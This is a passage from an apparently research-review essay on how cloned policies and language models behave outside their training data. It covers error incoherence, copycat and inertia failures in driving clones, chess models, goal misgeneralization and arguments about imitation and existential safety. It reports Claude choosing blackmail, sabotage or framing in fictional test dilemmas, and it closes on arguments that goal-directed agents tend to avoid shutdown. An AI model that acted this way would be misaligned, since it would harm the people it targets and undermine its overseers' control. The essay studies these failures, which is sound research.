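Hägele and colleagues also tested the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Learning to predict human text is a form of behavior cloning, but developers trained these models further, including with reinforcement learning, so the models' failures can't show what cloning produces by itself.

One test was GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Another was SWE-bench Verified, in which a model issues commands to work on 500 problems from real software projects, and unit tests check its code. On both, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

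Hard questions tend to need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this result. To control for it, the researchers split about 30 attempts at each GPQA question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was nearly the same in both groups, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer attempts. Splitting the SWE-bench attempts by number of actions gave a similar result.

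*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* offers an explanation for the correlation between longer attempts and more scattered answers that doesn't depend on the models. A short argument may support only one or two answers to a question, whereas a long one can make several seem plausible, so answers would vary more across longer attempts no matter who was answering. The correlation holds even if this explanation is right, but the experiment doesn't establish that acting for longer makes a model lose its aim.

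The results for model size are mixed. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the researchers grouped questions by how long one Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error in every group. As model size increased, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but rose on the hardest ones, where variance declined more slowly than bias. In the Gemma 3 family, as the first critique points out, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups and rose slightly only in the hardest.

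One of the authors replied that two of their three sources of evidence on scale, the survey and the cloned optimizer, show a clear positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence. The language model results are mixed. Because the survey relies on human judgment, the cloned optimizer is the only source in which measurements clearly link greater capability to less consistent failure.

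Averaging reduced error-incoherence more reliably than scale did. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If a model starts with a bias² of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, averaging 32 attempts lowers its error-incoherence from 0.75 to about 0.09. A larger reasoning budget also lowered error-incoherence slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, possibly because the models had more room to backtrack and correct themselves.

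A controller can average several predictions before it acts, though it can't average the results of actions it has already taken, such as driving off the road. Lazzati and colleagues found that action chunking works partly like this kind of ensemble. If averaging before each action makes a clone's recoveries more reliable, variance was causing at least some of the failures.

### Scattered outcomes and fixed goals

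A clone whose error is mostly variance may still be pursuing a goal clumsily. For example, a cloned optimizer might aim for a point one unit from the true minimum and typically miss that point by three units in a random direction. Its bias² would be 1 and its variance 9, so its error-incoherence would be 0.9. No single run would reveal the wrong target, but the average of 100 runs would typically fall within about 0.3 units of it.

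The first critique gives a similar example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but it could still have goals contrary to ours. One of the paper's authors replied that such a model would still be safer, because any goal it pursued without being trained to would differ between runs and change over time. That is true if the variance comes from changing goals, but the cloned optimizer in the example has the same wrong goal in every run, and its variance comes from pursuing that goal imprecisely.

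Johnston gave a better reason to take variance seriously. A highly capable system with the wrong objective should fail consistently, because it can pursue that objective effectively and has little reason to act at random. Inconsistent failure is therefore evidence against skilled pursuit of a wrong goal. Another commenter pointed out that random play is sometimes optimal, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses. For clones, the more important exception is lack of skill. Johnston's argument assumes that competence carries over to new situations, which is doubtful for a clone with no examples of how to act in them.

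A language model can also lose track of a goal it still has. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* describes coding agents that receive a clear request and, after a long series of intermediate requirements, write something that doesn't fulfill it. The post predicts that this kind of forgetting causes most of the measured incoherence. It proposes repeating the relevant information just before the decision to see whether the model then acts correctly, but reports no results. If the reminder worked, the incoherence would have come from forgetting in a model that was able to pursue the goal.

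The authors accepted part of the criticism. One of them wrote that "coherence" was a confusing name for a measure of whether errors agree across attempts, and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The team revised its summary accordingly, but the summary still presents the results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of goals nobody trained for.

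Hägele and colleagues also distinguish two sources of bias. A model may depart consistently from its training objective, or the objective may depart from what the developers intended. They believe the second kind hardly affected their tasks, but expect it to dominate where developers specify the objective badly. In behavior cloning, this second kind includes the demonstrator's faults. If a driver always cuts corners, a better clone will have less variance and so will cut corners more consistently.

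Researchers need to know the correct outcome to calculate bias. Multiple-choice answers, unit tests and the minimum of a function provide one, but open-ended situations often don't. Hägele and colleagues could still measure how much answers to open-ended safety questions varied by converting the text into vectors, and the variation generally grew with the length of the reasoning. But calculating variance's share of the error also requires knowing the bias. When a cloned driving policy ends up on the grass beside a road, the correct outcome might be to return to the lane or to stop. A clone that stops every time has no error if stopping is correct, but its error is entirely bias if it should have returned to the lane. Researchers can't use its error-incoherence to decide which standard to apply.

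## The case for defaults and copied habits

A clone can behave consistently in an unfamiliar state without having a goal. It might give much the same action whatever its camera shows, or it might keep applying a rule that matched the demonstrator's actions for the wrong reason. In both cases, its choice of action doesn't depend on the result, as when a robot keeps driving forward into a wall.

### Reversion to a constant prediction

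Researchers have often assumed that neural networks respond erratically to unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions often move toward one constant value instead. This value is close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the best single answer for a network that can't see its input:

> c* = the constant c with the lowest average loss ℓ(c, y) over all training labels y

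They trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews, and tested them on shifted versions of the same material, such as sketches of objects shown as photographs in training. They used cross-entropy loss for choosing a class, squared error for predicting a reward, and a Gaussian loss for predicting a mean and standard deviation.

Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The out-of-distribution score is the classifier's average confidence that test examples came from the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets look the same and 1 if the classifier can always separate them. As this score rose, the networks' predictions moved closer to the optimal constant. This happened with all three losses and for both image and text networks.

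Each layer of a network multiplies the incoming features by a matrix of weights and adds a bias, which is the same for every input. After training, the weights respond mainly to the few directions in which the training features vary. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so they shrink as they pass through the later layers, and the biases make up most of the output. Kang and colleagues calculated what some of their networks would output if the features at a late layer were zero, and the result was close to the optimal constant.

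Digits that the researchers had deliberately altered to fool a classifier were one exception. They produced larger features than normal digits, and the predictions moved away from the constant. Another exception was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs, which gave higher ages when the images contained speckled noise. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore produce a strong response if it contains something the network relies on.

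*Exactness at Inference* (2026) notes that the finding doesn't apply to every network. Some networks extend the last straight-line piece of the function they learned, so their outputs keep growing as the input moves away from the data. Reverting to a constant is more typical of networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images. A clone that steers from a camera is therefore more likely to revert to a default action than one that receives only a position and a speed.

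### What a default would look like in a policy

The optimal constant output for a clone depends on the loss and on how often the demonstrator took each action. Suppose a driver steered 20 degrees left in 10% of the recorded frames, straight ahead in 70% and 20 degrees right in 20%.

| Training loss | Default | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | The mean action | Steers 2 degrees right |
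| Absolute error | The median action | Goes straight |
| Cross-entropy, taking the likeliest action | The most frequent action | Goes straight |
| Cross-entropy, sampling an action | The overall action frequencies | Turns left in 10% of steps and right in 20% |

Repeated runs of the sampling clone would end in different places, which would make it look like a noisy clone. But its action frequencies, unlike those of purely random actions, would still match the recordings.

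A default can also look like caution. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for assigning an image to each of ten classes, or for abstaining. The reward was 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The average reward for naming any given class was therefore −3.5, so a network that reverted to average rewards would abstain. The network did abstain more often as the images became less familiar. An ordinary classifier almost never did, because no training image had "abstain" as its label. A clone is more like the ordinary classifier, and it will stop by default only if the demonstrator stopped often enough.

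In all of these tests, the networks labeled single images or reviews, and their answers had no effect on the next input, unlike a policy's actions in a rollout. Kang and colleagues leave imitation learning and tasks with several steps to future work. In a rollout, a default action might return the clone to familiar states, where it would stop using the default, or it might take the clone further from them.

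He, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test on a policy in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*. They trained a diffusion policy to make a real robot arm grasp a cup, using 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different position. They then added unfamiliar objects, changed the lighting, and replaced the view from the fixed camera with a picture of a cat or a dog. They scored each resulting movement by its similarity to the recorded ones, with 1 for an exact replay and 0.5 for a movement halfway between the two closest recordings.

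The score stayed close to 1 even with the cat and dog pictures, so the policy was replaying recorded movements rather than averaging them. With unfamiliar images, it seemed to fall back on one or two recordings. But the cup was still in a position from the training data, and in five of seven unfamiliar scenes the policy chose the recording that suited that position, so some of its apparent defaults may have been correct choices based on the wrist camera. The policy was trained on only 30 demonstrations, so the experiment can't show whether one trained on far more data would replay recordings in the same way.

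### Copied correlations

A clone can also learn a rule that predicts the demonstrator's actions without capturing the reason for them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is on in nearly every frame where the driver is braking, so a clone that sees the dashboard can get a low training error by braking only when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the clone never starts braking. A clone that can't see the dashboard drives better because it has to learn to brake when there is a pedestrian in front of the car.

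This mistake is an example of causal confusion, in which a clone relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but doesn't cause it. de Haan and colleagues tested for it in a simulated car that has to climb a hill, a one-legged hopping robot and three Atari games. They gave one set of clones the demonstrator's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol on the screen, and withheld it from another set. All the clones had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but those that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In *Pong*, the clones that received it had lower validation loss than those that didn't. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) uses the same kind of test, in which icons added to a simulated car's camera images reveal the action.

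Misleading information can also occur naturally. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which a clone with access to the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without. When driving, the clone with access covered 145 units of distance and needed 2.9 interventions, while the other covered 269 and needed 1.3.

A clone that sees a driver's past positions can infer the driver's past actions. Because drivers mostly repeat what they just did, the clone can learn to repeat the previous action too. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and the system records ten frames a second. A clone that always repeats the previous action is right in 299 of the 300 frames up to and including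 the one in which the driver sets off. It is wrong only in that last frame, but that error means it never leaves the light.

Wen and colleagues looked for copying in six simulated robots by training a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. The clones' actions were easier to predict than the demonstrators' in every task, and for the humanoid robot the prediction error was about 38 times lower. Clones that were more predictable relative to their demonstrators tended to earn less reward. One walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some clones of a running robot never moved.

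Predictable actions don't prove that a clone is copying, because a smooth controller would be predictable too. *Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) used a more direct test on a drone flying through simulated forests. Lee trained the clone on about 5.5 million frames from a program that had access to the forest map. The clone's median error on held-out frames was 0.02 meters per second, but it failed all 60 missions.

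Lee then replaced one input at a time with the same input from another frame. Replacing the drone's last command changed its new command by a median of 0.85 meters per second and brought it close to the correct command for the other frame. Replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by only 0.01 meters per second. When Lee retrained the clone without access to the last command, it copied the drone's measured velocity instead. Replacing the goal had almost no effect, which is strong evidence that the clone was not pursuing the demonstrator's goal.

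These swaps used frames from the demonstrator's own flights, so they show which rule the clone had learned but not whether it still followed that rule after drifting. Lee also tested two later versions of the policy, retrained with expert corrections, in states the drone had reached while flying under a learned policy. Swapping the previous command in those states still changed the new command by more than 1.1 meters per second, so copying can continue away from the demonstrations.

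### The car that stops and doesn't restart

Codevilla and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a similar habit in a clone driving in CARLA, an open-source simulator. The clone received one camera image, the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn left at the next junction". In the recordings it learned from, a stopped car nearly always stays stopped in the next frame. The clone learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so it stopped too often and had difficulty restarting. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem, and attribute a failure to it when the car stands still for at least the last eight seconds before time runs out.

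More data made it worse. Across four training runs, stalls became more common as the recordings grew from 2 to 100 hours. The appendix breaks failures down for clones trained on 10 and on 100 hours, and gives the share of episodes that ran out of time, which includes stalls:

| Test conditions | Empty town, 10 → 100 hours | Regular traffic, 10 → 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 1.3% → 2.3% | 0.3% → 3.0% |
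| New weather | 1.3% → 1.3% | 0.7% → 0.7% |
| New town | 12.7% → 7.7% | 12.0% → 10.3% |
| New town and new weather | 4.0% → 42.0% | 6.0% → 28.0% |

The large increase appears only when both the town and the weather are new. Codevilla and colleagues attribute the harm from extra data to its lack of variety, because additional hours of driving mostly repeat common situations and strengthen whatever correlations those contain.

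The 100-hour clone's permanent stops fit a habit tied to low speed better than a general preference for safety. In the empty version of the new town with new weather, it timed out ten times as often as the 10-hour clone, but it also crossed more traffic lights on red (78%, compared with 64%).

Chance in training also affects how a clone fails. In dense traffic, one of two clones that differed only in their random seed collided with other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop when nothing threatened it.

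A clone may also stall because it mistakes what it sees for a red light. In *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023) trained a clone to first predict whether the demonstrator was stopping for a light, a pedestrian or another vehicle, and then choose its controls. In the training town and weather, this cut inertia failures from 17% to 1% on empty roads and from 16% to 6% in dense traffic. They then inspected 50 episodes in which the improved clone still got stuck at traffic lights. In 56% of the green-light cases, the part of the image it weighted most heavily resembled red lights from the training data.

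The added training removed most of the stalls, which is evidence for the habit explanation because that training taught the clone to connect stopping with its causes. In the stalls that remained, the clone mistook green lights for red, so it may have been following the right rule with faulty vision. Misread lights needn't have caused the stalls that the training removed.

The CARLA figures date from 2019, and later driving models use much richer inputs. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) introduced a newer test based on real traffic recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. The test kept the first second of each recording but gave the car new destinations, such as a left turn where the original driver had gone straight. The paper's imitation-only planner reached the destination in 51% of the original scenarios. With the new destinations added,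 it succeeded in 21%, or 31% if at each step it followed whichever of its six predicted paths ended nearest the destination.

This drop is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because the planner doesn't receive the destination as an input. It predicts likely paths from the map and recent traffic, so the 21% partly measures how often the usual path happens to lead to the new destination. The 31% is a fairer figure, although the new routes may also be harder to drive. Zhou and colleagues count a run as "stuck" if the car doesn't arrive, crash or leave the road, so their 45% stuck rate for this version can include cars that were still moving.

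When the planner was also combined with reinforcement learning and given the destination, it reached 50% of the destinations and got stuck in only 1% of runs, but collisions rose from 16% to 22% and departures from the road from 9% to 27%. Many of the runs in which the car had previously got stuck would probably have ended in a collision or off the road if it had kept moving.

### When the average action is dangerous

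Suppose half the drivers in a dataset pass a tree on the left and half on the right. A clone trained with squared error learns the average and drives into the tree. This can happen even in states the demonstrators visited often, so *Physical AI* (2026) treats averaging different strategies as a separate problem from drift. A clone that reverts to a constant in unfamiliar states has the same problem, and its average also includes actions from unrelated situations. If a driver spent half the recording stopped and half at 10 meters per second, the average is 5 meters per second, which would take the car through a red light.

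Sampling from the recorded actions doesn't necessarily help. Say the car moves 0.3 meters to one side at each step and must be at least 1.5 meters off center after ten steps to miss the tree. A driver who keeps to one side ends up 3 meters off center. A clone that has reverted to a default chooses left or right independently at each step and misses the tree in only about 11% of runs. A policy that replays a whole recorded movement, as the robot arm did, would at least keep to one side.

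Such failures can be hard to spot. *Exactness at Inference* points out that a plausible mid-range output is less suspicious than one that grows without limit. A drone may keep flying at its usual speed in a sensible direction after its camera has stopped affecting its actions.

### Skilled recovery without a goal

A cloned policy can recover skillfully out of habit if its training data include recoveries. While recording their demonstrations, Codevilla and colleagues occasionally pushed the steering off course for between half a second and two seconds, then trained the clone on the demonstrator's corrections but not on the pushes. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a similar method in PilotNet, NVIDIA's network for steering from camera images, which learned to recover from artificially shifted and rotated views. When such a clone returns to its lane, it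 may only be repeating a correction it learned.

A learned correction can work farther out than any training example. If a clone is trained on displacements of up to one meter, it may learn to steer back by half its distance from the center line. If its network extrapolates that rule linearly, it will also recover from three meters away. Recovery from a new position therefore isn't enough to show that the clone has a goal.

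But the idea of a habit can explain too much, because almost any regular behavior can be described as one after the fact. The experiments above support several habits that make different predictions. If a drone enters unfamiliar terrain at 3 meters per second after demonstrations that averaged 2, reversion to the mean predicts that it will slow to 2, copying predicts that it will stay at 3, and replay predicts that it will repeat the speeds of some recorded flight. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say exactly when reversion occurs. To test this kind of explanation, a researcher has to name the habit first and then change the input it depends on, as Lee did with the drone's last command.

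Recoveries that require a new route are the hardest to explain as copied habits. If a fallen tree blocks the lane, a habit of steering back to the center takes the car into the tree. If a clone instead drove around the tree by a route absent from its recordings, and found another route when the researcher moved the tree, it would be responding to where its actions lead.

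## The case for the demonstrator's goal carried into new states

A clone could find its way around a fallen tree if it had learned where the driver was heading and could work out which actions lead there. The main argument for expecting this is that a purposeful demonstrator's actions are hard to predict without knowing the goal and working out how to reach it.

### Predicting someone who has a goal

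Suppose a delivery driver works in a town with 100 junctions. A clone could memorize the driver's next turn for each of the 9,900 pairs of starting junction and destination. If any one of 200 roads might be closed, the list grows to about 2 million entries, and the recordings would cover very few of them. A clone that learned the map and a way to search it would need far less memory and would turn correctly the first time a road closed. If training favors simple solutions, it should favor learning the map and search method over memorizing turns.

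Rohin Shah once suggested imitation learning as a way to build an agent that isn't goal-directed. The objection was that an imitator of a goal-directed agent can generalize beyond its training data only by performing the same sort of computation as that agent. An imitator that can't generalize is more like a tool.

Shah replied that people are only partly goal-directed, so a good imitation of a person would be too. He also described an assistant that pursues X because he does and switches to Y when he does. Its target is whatever his goal is, so it has less reason to protect itself or gather resources for its own purposes. If the assistant came across a new kind of resource, it would take the resource only if it was confident that he would, and would otherwise look for more evidence.

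This second reply assumes that the assistant keeps learning from the person. Shah accepted that a network trained only while he pursued X would probably keep pursuing X after he changed his mind. Most cloned policies are like that network, because engineers train them on a fixed set of recordings. Shah also thought that the imitation learning of the time would extrapolate differently from the human. Such an imitator might take the new resource, leave it alone or burn it.

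The prediction argument therefore shows what a clone would need in new states, but not that training provides it. Lee's drone learned from a program that flew toward goals, but changing the goal had almost no effect on the drone's commands.

### What the driver would do and what the driver wanted

Suppose the driver gives up on a blocked road after ten minutes and takes the parcel back to the depot. A clone that does what the driver would do also turns back, while one that pursues what the driver wanted keeps looking for a way through. Recordings of successful deliveries can't distinguish the two clones, because the clones differ only when the driver would fail, give up or overlook something.

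Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator of humans would do what a human would do. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be imitating humans very poorly, which an advanced imitator should not do. They contrast imitators with long-term planning agents, such as those trained by reinforcement learning, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as humanlike as possible.

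One objection is that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so history is weak evidence of what a person would do with that ability. A defender can answer that hardly anyone wants their own family and friends to die, and that people usually gain power gradually, so a good imitator would too. Both points are plausible, but they are based on people who never had such power. An imitator that had it would be in a state its demonstrators never visited. If imitators are safe only because they are no more capable than people, their safety doesn't come from their humanlike motives.

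David Krueger raised a different concern. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct it, a clone may learn to "accomplish X optimally" rather than "accomplish X as a human would", because the first rule is often simpler. For example, a person might plan over a limited period while the clone learns to plan without that limit.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all of its data, and that a model that behaves like a human in most contexts but optimally in a few special ones would be needlessly complicated. They add that even very thorough human work is easy to distinguish from taking over the world to make sure of a result. They expect an advanced learning algorithm to make any small change to the model that would fit the data better.

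Whether this reply works depends on the recordings. Suppose a person plans ten steps ahead and every recorded task can be finished within ten steps. A planner that looks 1,000 steps ahead would choose the same actions, so the training loss would be the same for both horizons. A huge collection of human behavior probably contains many cases where the two planners would act differently, but 50 demonstrations of a robot arm may contain none.

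Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that anything able to simulate a person's means-end reasoning must contain that ability. Cohen and Hutter accept that such a system might contain a planning subroutine, but point out that the subroutine only returns a plan for the goal and actions it is given. A plan to manufacture computers by sending emails does nothing until something sends the emails. But a cloned robot policy's output goes straight to the motors. If a planning subroutine determined that output, the robot would carry out the plan, whatever goal the subroutine had acquired in training.

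### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Weak chess players want to win but often blunder. A clone that does what they would do should blunder about as often, while one that pursues a win should play as well as it can.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained transformers to predict the moves in human chess games from Lichess. The models had 50 million parameters and received the moves as text, without the board or the rules. Each model learned only from players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, but the model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

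The improvement depended on temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses among the moves it predicts. At temperature 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts a player would. At 0.001, where the two models reached 1500, it nearly always plays the move it rates most likely.

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position and the other 60% divide evenly among six different blunders. A clone at temperature 1 plays the best move 40% of the time. A clone at a very low temperature always plays the most common move, which here is the best one because each blunder has a probability of only 10%. If the 60% all made the same blunder, the low-temperature clone would make it every time.

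Zhang and colleagues proved that a perfect clone at temperature 1 can't beat the best of its demonstrators when they all face the same positions, because its expected reward is the average of theirs. In 100 games played by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. Much of this came from large gains in a few positions. A low temperature works like a majority vote among the demonstrators, so this pattern is expected if players mostly choose reasonable moves but occasionally make blunders that others would avoid.

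The failure of the 1500 model also fits this explanation. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, moves varied less in the games capped at 1500 than in those capped at 1000, so a vote had fewer scattered errors to remove. A clone pursuing a win wouldn't need its demonstrators to disagree in order to outplay them. This evidence isn't conclusive because the other two models also stopped at about 1500, which may be the limit for a network of this size that isn't given the board position.

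Averaging out errors can therefore explain the gain without the network having a goal, and Zhang and colleagues say their result isn't evidence of solutions no human expert could devise. But the network can't just choose the most common move in each position, since most positions after about move 16 occur only once in the data. It has to combine what players did in similar positions, which requires some generalization.

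The same effect appears in a non-competitive task. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on paragraphs written by 100 simulated experts about fictional people and places. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. When the model gave its most likely answer, it answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

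Abreu and colleagues distinguish this from *skill generalization*, in which a model answers a question that none of its experts could. Suppose one expert knows where a person was born and another knows who governs that place. A model that has learned both facts might combine them to name the governor of the person's birthplace. Combining facts in this way is closer to acting well in a state no demonstrator visited, but it still doesn't require a goal.

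### Unfamiliar chess boards

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tests a clone on kinds of boards that were excluded from its training data. The demonstrator was Stockfish, a chess program that searches through possible continuations before it moves. The clone, a transformer with about 270 million parameters, learned Stockfish's choices on more than 500 million boards and had to choose a move without searching. The researchers removed about 2.5 million boards that are possible only after a pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens.

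They then compared the clone's moves with those of a newer version of Stockfish:

| Board | Legal move | Stockfish's top choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| More pieces of one type than a game starts with | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Two to four white rooks and 3 to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

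Agreement with Stockfish can understate the clone's skill when many moves are equally good, as they often are for a player with three queens. Puzzles are a fairer test because usually only one move works at each step. The clone solved 58.8% of ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of puzzles with promoted pieces, so it could find winning sequences on boards unlike any in its training data, which a memorized list of positions could not do. But these boards are only mildly unfamiliar, because a promoted queen moves like any other queen.

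On the boards full of knights, by contrast, the clone still followed most of the rules but lost nearly all of its strength. If such a board has 70 legal moves, a random legal move would be in Stockfish's top ten 14% of the time, about as often as the clone's move was. Extra knights move like any other knight, so a clone that had learned to search for checkmate as Stockfish does should still have played well.

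The clone might still have been aiming for checkmate while badly misjudging the board. But the prediction argument holds only if the clone performs the demonstrator's computation in new situations, and on these boards it evidently did not.

### Knowing where untried actions lead

To pursue a goal in a new state, a clone must predict, at least roughly, what its actions will do there. Some robot policies, called world-action models, predict what will happen next and then infer an action that fits the prediction. Yu (2026) proved in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* that this need not be planning, although it looks like it.

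Suppose drivers pass a tree on the left 60% of the time and on the right 40% of the time. A world-action model predicts a view from the left with probability 0.6 and then steers left to match it. A plain clone steers left with probability 0.6 directly. In general,

> Σ P(future) × P(action | future) = P(action)

where the sum runs over all possible futures and every probability comes from the demonstrations. With unlimited data and perfect training, the two models therefore have the same action probabilities in the situations the demonstrator visits. Predicting the future may still help in practice, because a model can learn from large video collections and may make better use of limited data.

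Planning requires a different prediction. A planner must predict what would happen if the car steered left and what would happen if it steered right, then pick the action with the better outcome. Recordings can't always supply this information. In one of Yu's examples, the demonstrator always takes an action worth 1/2. The other action is worth 1 in one possible world and 0 in another, but the recordings are identical in both. Any policy learned from them falls at least 1/4 short of the best possible result in one of the two worlds, and a clone that always copies the demonstrator falls 1/2 short in the world where the other action is worth 1. Trying the other action once would reveal its value.

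The equality between the two models holds only in states the demonstrator visits. Elsewhere they may act differently, and the proof doesn't establish which would recover better. A model trained on a wide range of video might already be able to predict much about the effects of actions absent from the demonstrations. Yu proposes testing this by checking a model's predictions for several specified actions from the same state, then measuring whether comparing those predictions improves the model's choices.

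### The wrong goal

A clone may have the skill to pursue a goal in new states and still pursue the wrong one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied agents that keep their skills in a new environment but appear to use them for a goal other than the one they were trained on. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

A well-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" were both training-compatible goals, meaning that the agent's actions on the training levels were optimal for either.

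The agent learned by reinforcement learning, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about clones. But recordings of a player who always finds the coin at the right-hand end would contain the same ambiguity, and cloning provides no reward signal to resolve it.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was moving to the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. When they made the wall passable, the agent went through and kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The network that estimated future reward during training gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned something different from the policy. The test supports "move right" over "move to the wall", but an agent with a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles would also have gone through.

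To distinguish a wrong goal from lost skill, the researchers compared two explanations of an agent's run in a small grid world. Either the agent was heading for a particular square, or it was following a policy not optimized for anything. They constructed runs to check their definition. A run to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a run by a policy that had memorized one path and moved randomly elsewhere. They note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

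When only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin much more reliably. For a clone, the equivalent would be 20 recordings out of 1,000 in which the player turns aside to collect a coin. A clone that always runs right would copy the other 980 perfectly but have a higher loss on those 20.

That penalty can be too small to matter when training is imperfect. If the coin is elsewhere in 1% of levels, ignoring it reduces the average reward by at most 1%, assuming every coin is worth the same. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that approximately maximizing average reward can therefore leave an agent with the wrong goal, while approximately minimizing its worst expected regret (the gap between its reward and the best achievable) prevents this. In grid-world experiments, agents trained on randomized levels still learned wrong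 goals, and methods based on regret were more robust. The cloning loss is also an average, so rare demonstrations that reveal the goal may have little influence on a clone.

### Demonstrations that include reasons

Demonstrators can also make their goals clearer by explaining their actions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of such explanations on Anthropic's language model Claude, using fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions in 22% of cases on average.

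The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant refusing to misbehave in very similar dilemmas. This is behavior cloning applied to a model with extensive earlier training, and it reduced the rate only to 15%. They then had Claude write new responses under extra instructions, such as to think carefully about its role and respect social rules, and removed the instructions before training. These responses contained more ethical reasoning, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%, or about 1% with a larger set of the same kind.

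In another dataset, users described their own ethical problems and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, but the assistant never faced a dilemma itself. Training on 3 million tokens (pieces of text) of this advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of the similar dilemmas, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

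Here, training on advice to other people was more efficient than training on demonstrations that resembled the test, although the advice included no examples of the assistant using tools or acting on its own. A copied habit should transfer best from similar demonstrations, so the model must have learned something more general than which action to take in a particular scene. That could be a goal, but it could also be a set of principles or a picture of how a character called Claude behaves.

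Kutasov and colleagues think Claude originally misbehaved because its safety training didn't cover these situations, so it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters before that training. In one test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment.

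Cohen and Hutter considered a similar possibility, in which an imitator continues a story about a superintelligent AI. They thought this was unlikely unless someone deliberately set up such a story, and that the result would still be limited to what a human author could write. That limit rules out a plan that would really take over the world, since no author knows one. But an imitator can still do harm without being more capable than the people it imitates, because plenty of authors can write a convincing blackmail letter.

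The Claude tests measure whether a model avoids certain actions, not whether it finds new ways to achieve a goal. Most cloned robots also lack Claude's earlier training on a vast range of human writing, which may explain why a small amount of advice had such a broad effect. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work, and they tested the methods mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models.

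## The case for keeping options open

In an unfamiliar state, a robot running a cloned policy might pursue a goal that no demonstrator had and that nobody can identify. Its behavior could still be partly predictable, because most goals are easier to achieve for a robot that is switched on and can still get to many other states. A robot with almost any goal therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown and dead ends.

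Two theorems formalize this reasoning by counting goals. Both concern planning or reinforcement learning, so working out what they imply for a cloned policy takes some effort.

### Counting outcomes in Pac-Man

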